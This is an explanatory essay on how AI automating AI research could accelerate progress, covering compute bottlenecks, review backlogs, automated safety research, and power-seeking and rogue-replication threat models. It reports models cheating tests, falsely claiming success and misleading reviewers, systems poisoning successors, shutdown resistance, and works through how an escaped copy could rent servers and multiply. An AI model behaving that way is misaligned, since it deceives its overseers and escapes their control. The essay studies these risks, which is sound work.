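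Cunningham and colleagues show how such an imbalance could produce a *growth spurt*, a temporary acceleration that at first looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose a system's computing costs are split equally between two necessary processes. If AI makes one process almost free but cannot improve the other, total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling, as Amdahl's law implies. Some parts of AI software also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, while other parts of AI software have improved by orders of magnitude.

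Historical estimates of r could also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for a finished model. Chan and colleagues add that the usual models may undervalue ability because they treat better AI as equivalent to more researchers, and a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

### Do experiments have to grow with frontier models?

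Better software can increase the number of AI researchers, but not the number of processors for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending and people for the rest. In a standard economic model (the Cobb–Douglas function), doubling the researchers while the hardware stays fixed would increase effective research effort by only 26%. This divides every estimate of r by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, which is too low to sustain the loop.

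That result depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are *substitutes*, and enough researchers can make up for a lack of processors. When σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and a fixed supply of processors limits the speed of research, however many researchers there are. The Cobb–Douglas function is the case where σ equals 1.

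Even if compute and researchers are complements, the limit on the speed of software progress may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a case where the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster. Progress would stop accelerating at that point, but a year of progress at the old pace would take about 12 days. If σ were close to zero, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing.

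Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that wages fell as a share of research spending. Buyers behave this way when one input can replace another, and the paper's estimate of σ was 2.58.

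Whitfill and Wu then considered whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. If researchers do need such experiments, companies were spending a growing share of their money on them even as their relative price rose, which suggests that the companies couldn't do without them. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

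More efficient algorithms do not remove the bottleneck in the second version. A technique that halves the computing power an experiment needs also lets the company train a model that would previously have needed twice the computing power. Researchers then need to test their ideas at this new frontier, so the company can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before on the same hardware.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that a team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and validate. This is a reason to expect that experiments will have to grow. The earlier example of training on human feedback fits this finding, since tests on small models might not have shown that it was useful.

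However, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that further research could improve these predictions. Whitfill and Wu's second model represents this ability with a number, x. If trials at a thousandth of the frontier size give reliable results, x is 1,000, and the company can run a thousand useful trials with the compute needed for one full-sized experiment. Whitfill and Wu's conclusion holds for any constant x, however large. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, x would rise with each round and the shortage of experiments would ease. We cannot tell from data on human researchers whether that would happen.

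The data have other weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company's research computing was always a third as large as its training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may define experiments differently. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant over the years, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could badly distort the frontier estimate.

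Even people who expect a strong feedback loop may think hardware matters a lot. In a discussion under *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, one reader guessed that cutting a company's computing power to a fifth would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with human researchers and about 3.5 times slower with automated ones, because automated researchers need computing power to run as well as for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose testing how much progress depends on computing power by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. They concede that checking whether a method works at the frontier may require a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

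### Training hardware, data and time

Fixed hardware could also limit how much good ideas help once researchers have found them. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that progress in training algorithms has been faster at frontier scale (about 2.5 times a year) than at small scale (about 1.5 times). The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in little ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once they needed larger training runs than the available hardware allowed. Past estimates of r come from years when training runs were growing four- to fivefold annually, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have depended on that growth. If so, the estimates would be too high for a loop on fixed hardware.

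Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Models can generate their own training data where they can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. This is largely true of AI research too, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new version learns faster, while feedback in biology is slower and more expensive.

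The feedback loop might speed up *narrow* abilities more than *broad* ones. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only the abilities that help improve algorithms need to feed back into research. An AI system could become vastly better at optimising code and proving theorems while its usefulness in medicine or management improved slowly. Narrow progress could also improve broad abilities, for instance if the system discovered how to learn a new field from a handful of examples.

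Training time creates a problem for the later doublings. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes only about 16 days, while training a leading model can take three months or more. A company could not train a new leading model for each doubling, so it would have to rely on shorter training runs or improve an existing model. Forethought argues that shorter runs might let the loop keep speeding up, but Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far these methods could go.

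### Tasks that AI cannot do

Most estimates of r cover the period after AI has automated all research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli models the earlier period, when people still do some of the tasks. During that period, the feedback loop requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. Efficiency gains alone leave the human tasks as a bottleneck. If AI only learns to do more tasks, a fixed amount of hardware has to be divided among all of them, leaving too few copies of the AI to work on each.

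The model has separate measures of returns for efficiency and capability progress, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. *Efficiency returns* are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Capability returns* are the number of times a company's research ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. This ceiling is the most research the company could do if AI labour were unlimited and only the human tasks held it back. AI never automates every task in this model, but it can still cause an explosion if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks quickly enough.

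Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, barely above the dividing line, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

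The speed of efficiency progress affects this result more than all the other inputs combined, and published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so the 49% covers only whether AI could replace human thinking quickly enough. If experiments must grow with frontier models, a software-only explosion is less likely.

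### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the loop was strong enough in 2026, when people and AI systems were doing research together. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

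For the return to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and this makes the third quantity about 6.5. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

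Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers more productive. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, or roughly 9% more productive per point. Multiplying the three quantities then gives a little under 0.6, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

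A different estimate of algorithmic progress could reverse this conclusion. Whitfill and Cunningham took their estimate of threefold progress a year from a 2024 study, but they also cite Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which gives a rate of tenfold a year when all improvements in training are included. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the evidence for a bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

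The pace of progress may not reveal when the loop crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder, using a number much like an epidemic's reproduction number. Above the threshold, an improvement in one development cycle leads to a larger one in the next. This can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be very fast below the threshold if researchers are highly productive for other reasons.

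A company can also add hardware, which the software-only models leave out. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which the company spends on processors and data to help it build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop, but it could relieve shortages of computing power for experiments and training. Here, too, the company receives the money and decides what to buy, so the AI does not need to acquire resources itself.

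## What other dangers come from speed alone?

A fast, human-level AI researcher could do serious harm without an intelligence explosion and without acquiring any processors of its own. People would have to check its work, decide what to do with its discoveries and protect others from the dangerous ones, all at roughly the speed they work now. A strong feedback loop would widen the gap between its speed and theirs, but a steady tenfold speed-up might be enough to cause harm.

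### Human review falls behind

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, and each produces work every day that takes a person one hour to review. The company has 2,000 technical staff who can each spend two hours a day on review. Together they can do 4,000 of the 30,000 hours of review needed each day, so they can check about 13% of the work. To check everything, each of them would have to review for 15 hours a day. If more efficient software lets the company run twice as many agents on the same hardware, the share they can check falls below 7%.

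A 13% sample is more likely to catch a common flaw than a rare one. If staff pick work at random, a flaw that occurs in a single piece of work has an 87% chance of going unread. If the same flaw occurs in ten pieces, there is about a 76% chance that someone reads at least one of them. Staff could do better by starting with the work that matters most. If a tenth of the output could cause serious damage, they could read all of it and still have 1,000 hours left for the rest. But they would first have to identify that tenth, and a small change to a script that filters training data may look harmless.

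Anthropic has run into a mild version of this problem. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review had become a bottleneck. Lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain, as the company acknowledges, but someone still has to read them. A Claude model now checks every proposed change before it is merged. In Anthropic's test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have got through.

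*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap may grow not only because of the volume of work, but also because staff who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the detailed knowledge that helps them spot mistakes. Individual decisions may also matter more, because approving the next model could mean a much larger jump in ability than it does today.

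Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave logs and written reasoning, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Staff who spend less time on routine work have more time for review, although their managers may prefer that they use it to make models more capable. Chan and colleagues consider reliably using AI systems to oversee other AI systems to be an unsolved problem.

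A company can avoid a backlog by making its agents wait for review. In the example, this would mean giving up 87% of their output, which is hard to justify to investors when a competitor does not wait. An honest mistake in unread work can be enough to cause harm, even without misalignment or misuse. A misaligned system would also be harder to detect if much of its work went unread.

### Flawed systems help train their successors

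Some of the unread work may go into the next model. AI researchers can write its training data, choose which behaviour to reward and design its safety tests. Chan and colleagues warn that if oversight is weak, a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. Its job already involves changing the training code, so it would not have to break out of the company's network as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

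The next model could also turn out badly even if no system is trying to do harm. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a company that gradually automates its safety research. Agent N works with people to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. A mistake in one assessment can therefore lead to a flawed model helping with the next assessment.

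If each assessment has a 2% chance of approving a seriously flawed model, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations is about 18%. People might catch a flawed model later, while using it, but they have much less time to do so if a company gets through ten generations in two years instead of a decade.

An assessment can be wrong even if every result in it is right. Suppose three tests would each miss a scheming model 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it in one case in a thousand. If they fail on the same cases, all three miss it in one case in ten, so an assessor who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of missing it a hundredfold. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlation to be stronger in automated research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods.

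They also expect reviewers to find AI errors harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Other mistakes are hard to spot because a person would be unlikely to make them. For instance, an agent might save a test under the file name "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Current models already misreport their work, at least under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures, which show that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but they may find it harder when the task is to judge whether evidence shows that a model is safe.

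Other sciences often correct their mistakes through later experiments. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and the error did no lasting harm to physics. But a company that wrongly concludes its model is safe may discover the mistake only after deploying it, and by then the damage may be irreversible.

This danger can begin with misalignment, when a system sabotages its successor, or with misuse, when an outsider tampers with the training data. It can also begin with an honest mistake, which may itself produce a misaligned model. Anthropic thinks today's rare misaligned behaviour could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. It also thinks sufficiently aligned models might find solutions people have missed, or stop development if they found none.

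### Threats can outrun defences

Faster research does not speed up every step between a discovery and its effects. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines. Chan and colleagues point out that viruses copy themselves and spread from person to person. But people have to manufacture, transport and administer each dose of a vaccine.

Suppose attackers need two years to design a dangerous virus. Defenders start at the same time and need one year to design a vaccine and another to produce and distribute it, so the vaccine is ready when the virus is. If AI makes both kinds of design work ten times faster, designing the virus takes 2.4 months and designing the vaccine takes 1.2. Production and distribution still take a year, so the population is unprotected for almost 11 months after the virus is ready. Amdahl's law applies here too. AI speeds up both sides' research equally, but defenders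 fall behind because half of their work is physical and doesn't speed up.

In computer security, both attack and defence are mostly digital, so AI could in principle help them equally. Even there, human organisations can slow the defenders down, and an attacker needs only one unpatched vulnerability. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security initiative, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to Anthropic, the bottleneck in cyber defence then moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

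The order in which abilities arrive also matters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of AI systems that can predict when and how people might attack with weapons of mass destruction. If developers can automate the research behind such forecasts before the research behind the weapons, acceleration could make the world safer. The reverse order would be dangerous, as when models that can help make biological weapons arrive before reliable safeguards against misuse.

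An attack with an engineered virus usually requires misuse, though a misaligned system could also cause one. Change that outpaces society's ability to adapt can also do harm without misuse or misalignment. For example, AI could displace workers faster than they can retrain, or push governments into hasty laws. Society may have longer to adapt than these examples suggest, because attackers also need time to build supply chains and run physical experiments.

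### Whoever controls the researchers gains a lead

A small lead becomes much more valuable when research speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four months. If the leading developer began to make progress ten times faster, it would achieve in those four months what used to take more than three years. Its rivals might then speed up too, but the leader would have had time to use its advantage.

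A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyber operations. Rivals who expected this could threaten or attack first, so the prospect of a decisive lead might be dangerous even if nobody ever gained one. A company with secret access to a frontier system could also use it to influence key officials with carefully targeted persuasion. The checks that companies, states and branches of government place on one another depend on no single actor being able to out-think and out-execute all the rest.

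Power could also become more concentrated inside the company. A company that needs thousands of researchers has to keep their cooperation, and any of them may object to a project or refuse to work on it. If AI replaces most of them, a handful of people could decide to build and deploy dangerous systems with few internal checks. Governments that automate important functions may also need fewer people's consent to seize or consolidate power.

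Someone could deliberately use AI researchers to seize power. This misuse works best with a perfectly obedient system, so better alignment doesn't protect against it and may even help the person giving the orders. But a company could also gain a dangerous amount of power without planning to, by being the first to have such researchers.

The lead may not last, because ideas and models spread to competitors. Some advances also favour defence, which could make relations between rivals more stable. Much depends on how quickly the first developer can put its research to practical use, since it has to deal with the same factories, regulators and slow experiments as everyone else.

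### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers which of these dangers worried them. They invited 182 and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

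Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their specific concerns varied:

| Concern | Transcripts raising it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research amplifies other AI risks | 18 |
| AI develops faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| Power becomes concentrated | 6 |
| People lose their jobs or become irrelevant | 6 |
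| Commercial pressure outweighs safety | 3 |

The study's abstract lists concentration of power among the concerns participants raised most often, but it appears in only six transcripts. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, which would make concentration of power more likely. A fifth thought companies would release them. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Those who expected a release often said that companies would need the revenue.

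Many participants doubted the more dramatic scenarios. In sixteen transcripts, participants questioned explosive growth on technical grounds, though only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. One researcher at a leading company thought people were wrong to imagine a sudden event that had not yet begun: "to me, it seems much more gradual." If change is gradual and observable, governments have more time to respond, and a company can see its review backlog growing, though it must still decide to act.

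The sample is not representative of AI researchers. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through professional contacts and recommendations, so people who had already thought about the subject were more likely to take part. Only one author identified the themes in the transcripts. The counts include only participants who raised a concern in conversation, so someone who did not mention concentrated power may still have worried about it. The interviews took place before the rapid automation of coding in 2026, which may have changed some minds.

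### Can fast researchers make AI safer just as quickly?

The main reply to all these worries is that a company can use its fast AI researchers for safety work. They could look for flaws in the next model, build better tools for human reviewers and help design defences against attack.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) tested whether AI, which was already helping to build new models, could also help with alignment. AI agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

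*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader test at Anthropic. It covered ten common faults in language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper proposing a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on.

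The score was based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The final score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that produced no improvement on one of them scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For each fault, they also hid one benchmark from the agents.

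The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced almost every fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But such attempts have become cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150.

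In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on only about 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the score covered only the ten faults in the study.

The experiment was also hard to review. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues had other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 inspect the code for cheating. The reviewers found 39 cases (2.4%). In most, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because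 reviewers that share the agents' weights may also share their blind spots.

### Why safety research may speed up less

All ten faults had benchmarks, so the agents could learn from hundreds of quick trials. Much of the research that makes models more capable has the same advantage. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research often lacks such clear feedback, because nobody can safely test directly whether a model will behave badly in situations where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the model they care about. These substitutes are even less reliable if the model hides its misbehaviour.

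Better tests could solve part of this problem, but some would be slow. Chen and colleagues expect certain faults to appear only when a model works on a task for days. In a month, one processor can run about 1,400 half-hour trials but only ten that last three days. Faster thinking does not shorten the longer trials. The study therefore supports the main reply for faults that researchers can already measure quickly, but it also warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

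The difference could accumulate quickly. If, to use invented figures, capability research became ten times faster and safety research three times faster, one calendar year would bring what used to be ten years of progress in capability and three in safety. Real figures are scarce. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic was in capability, so it can't be used to estimate how much safety research sped up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* found little data on whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, and recommends that companies start measuring this.

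There are two main proposals for getting reliable safety work out of AI researchers when people cannot check the answers. One is to train them on easier problems that people can check and hope the skill carries over. The other, *scalable oversight*, includes methods that break a hard judgement into parts small enough for people to assess. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people cannot confirm the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder work, and that checking each part separately can miss a blind spot the parts share.

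A developer can compensate for slower safety research by giving it more processors or by delaying the next model until the long tests finish. The developer can do either because it owns every machine, but both would reduce its lead over competitors that do neither.

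## What makes a system that can acquire resources dangerous?

A developer can delay or stop a fast AI researcher because it owns the machines the researcher runs on, but it lacks that control over a system that pays for its own machines. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that today's agents typically run on computing power and tools that a person provides, so people usually assume that a person stays in charge. An agent that could earn money and reliably buy computing power with it would no longer depend on any single user. However, it might never use that ability, or might use it and run out of money within a week.

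### Why resources help with most goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the original argument that AI systems with many different goals would gather resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that remain unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More energy and hardware would help it play more or better chess, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to avoid harming people. Omohundro therefore expected even a chess robot to resist shutdown, copy itself to other machines and try to steal resources, unless its designers had been very careful.

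*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) develops the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim. An agent can use extra computing power to run faster or longer, and extra materials to build backups and defences. Even a modest goal may not remove the incentive. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as it loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do.

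Bostrom accepts that less powerful agents may often find acquiring resources not worth the effort, if they have no easy way to do it or face competitors of similar ability. Suppose an agent has to fix a program by Friday. A second server would help a little, but earning the rent for it would take until Tuesday. The agent has some reason to want the server, but a much stronger reason to keep working on the program.

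### The gap between useful and catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. How much an agent pursues also matters, since most people want a monthly salary but very few try to rule the world. An argument for existential catastrophe therefore has to show that AI agents would probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not show this.

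In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of decision problems, keeping options open tends to be the best choice under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. For example, an agent might have to either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or continue and choose among three others. If someone assigns four different values to these outcomes at random, shutdown has the highest value only a quarter of the time, so the agent does better to avoid it in the other three-quarters. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

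Thorstad replaces the single shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 outcomes and carrying on still has three, the best outcome lies in Dreamland 80% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. Either that is right and developers have an easy remedy, or it is absurd and counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do. A developer also trains a particular agent, whose values are not drawn at random from all possible values.

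In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that one often cannot say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. If one option lets the agent choose later between outcomes A and B, and another lets it choose between C and D, neither gives more power in general. Absolute or near-absolute power would let an agent bring about almost any outcome, so the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining such power than that of a program that has just rented its first server.

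Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches a more sceptical result. It finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. According to Tarsney, Gallow does not think that power-seeking is among the convergent goals. Critics reply that an agent gathers resources to use them later, so a model in which it makes only one choice leaves out the main reason to gather them.

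These proofs concern idealised agents, and language models may behave differently. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the fear that AI systems will follow instructions so literally that the results are disastrous, but a model's answer in conversation may not match its behaviour during a long and difficult task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an agent might take extra computing power because training rewards aggressive problem-solving by whatever means are available. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent with that habit could take processors because its task was hard and it had a way to get them, even if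 it had no lasting desire for power.

### How a system could escape and multiply

In 2024, METR described a threat model called *rogue replication*, in which a model's weights leave the developer's control and copies of the model earn money, buy computing power, resist shutdown and grow in number. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, divides the necessary abilities in a similar way. A system has to obtain resources, get its weights out of the developer's control, start a copy on new hardware, and keep that copy running for a long time.

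A model's weights can get out if a thief steals them, the model copies them, or the developer publishes them, in which case nobody has to defeat any security. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent inside a major laboratory that gathers extra computing power over several weeks, copies its weights to outside servers, and then earns money to rent more servers.

A copy outside the developer's control then needs a steady income to rent computers, so reliability matters more than brilliance. An agent that completes two out of three programming jobs may lose its clients, even if that success rate impresses researchers. The copy also needs a provider that will accept its money, and the identity checks described earlier make this harder.

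To stay in operation, a system has to cope with broken hardware, changes in providers' terms and the loss of clients, as well as avoid deliberate shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into *exfiltration*, or getting the weights out, and *adaptation*. A copy that can't adapt may fail at the first unexpected change. The paper also connects replication with *situational awareness*, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances.

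The population grows only if each copy starts, on average, more than one lasting new copy before it shuts down. If there are 1,000 copies and each starts an average of 1.1 successors, there will be about 2,600 copies after ten generations, compared with about 350 if the average is 0.9. A small change in conditions can therefore decide whether the population spreads or dies out, and people can make it shrink without finding every copy.

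### Can a copy pay its own rent?

Suppose one copy of an AI system runs on a server with eight H100 processors, rented at $2 per processor per hour. The server costs $384 a day. If the copy earns $500 a day, it keeps $116 a day. Starting another copy costs $3,480, about nine days' rent, which covers deposits, set-up and time without income. The first copy can save that in 30 days.

If every copy does the same, the population doubles every 30 days. After 12 doublings, or just under a year, there are 4,096 copies on about 33,000 processors. If the copies pool their savings, a large population doubles about every 21 days, because each new copy contributes from its first day.

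The size of the market would soon limit growth at this rate. The 4,096 copies would pay about $143 million in rent per quarter. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a company that rents out AI processors, earned $575 million from its AI cloud in the second quarter of 2026, about four times the copies' rent. After eight more doublings, more than a million copies would pay about $37 billion per quarter, some 64 times Nebius's figure. Growth would have to slow before then, even if nobody tried to stop it.

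The example also depends on a low rent of $2 an hour, which was realistic at the start of 2026. An H100 rented for slightly under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in World Journal's Chinese-language news report *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives lower prices for one-year contracts, but these also rose, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Customers who avoid long commitments pay more. Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists a prepaid Amazon server at $5.97 per processor.

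| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 8 per day | Left from $500 | Time to save $3,480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $326 | $174 | 20 days |
| $2.00 (assumed) | $384 | $116 | 30 days |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $451 | $49 | 71 days |
| $3.00 (approximate rental price, August 2026) | $576 | −$76 | never |
| $4.50 (Nebius on demand, October 2026) | $864 | −$364 | never |
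| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid, October 2026) | $1,146 | −$646 | never |

The copy breaks even at a rent of about $2.60 an hour. Estimates of the rise in rents differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from another provider, Ornn, that show H100 rents up 35% since January, which would raise $2 to $2.70, still too much for the copy. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, notes that interruptible capacity can cost less than $2, but the provider can take it back at any time, interrupting both the copy's work and its income.

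Money may not be enough to get a server. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out across all types of processor in early 2026, as existing customers held on to what they had. A large model might also need more than one server. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes, while a server with eight standard H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory.

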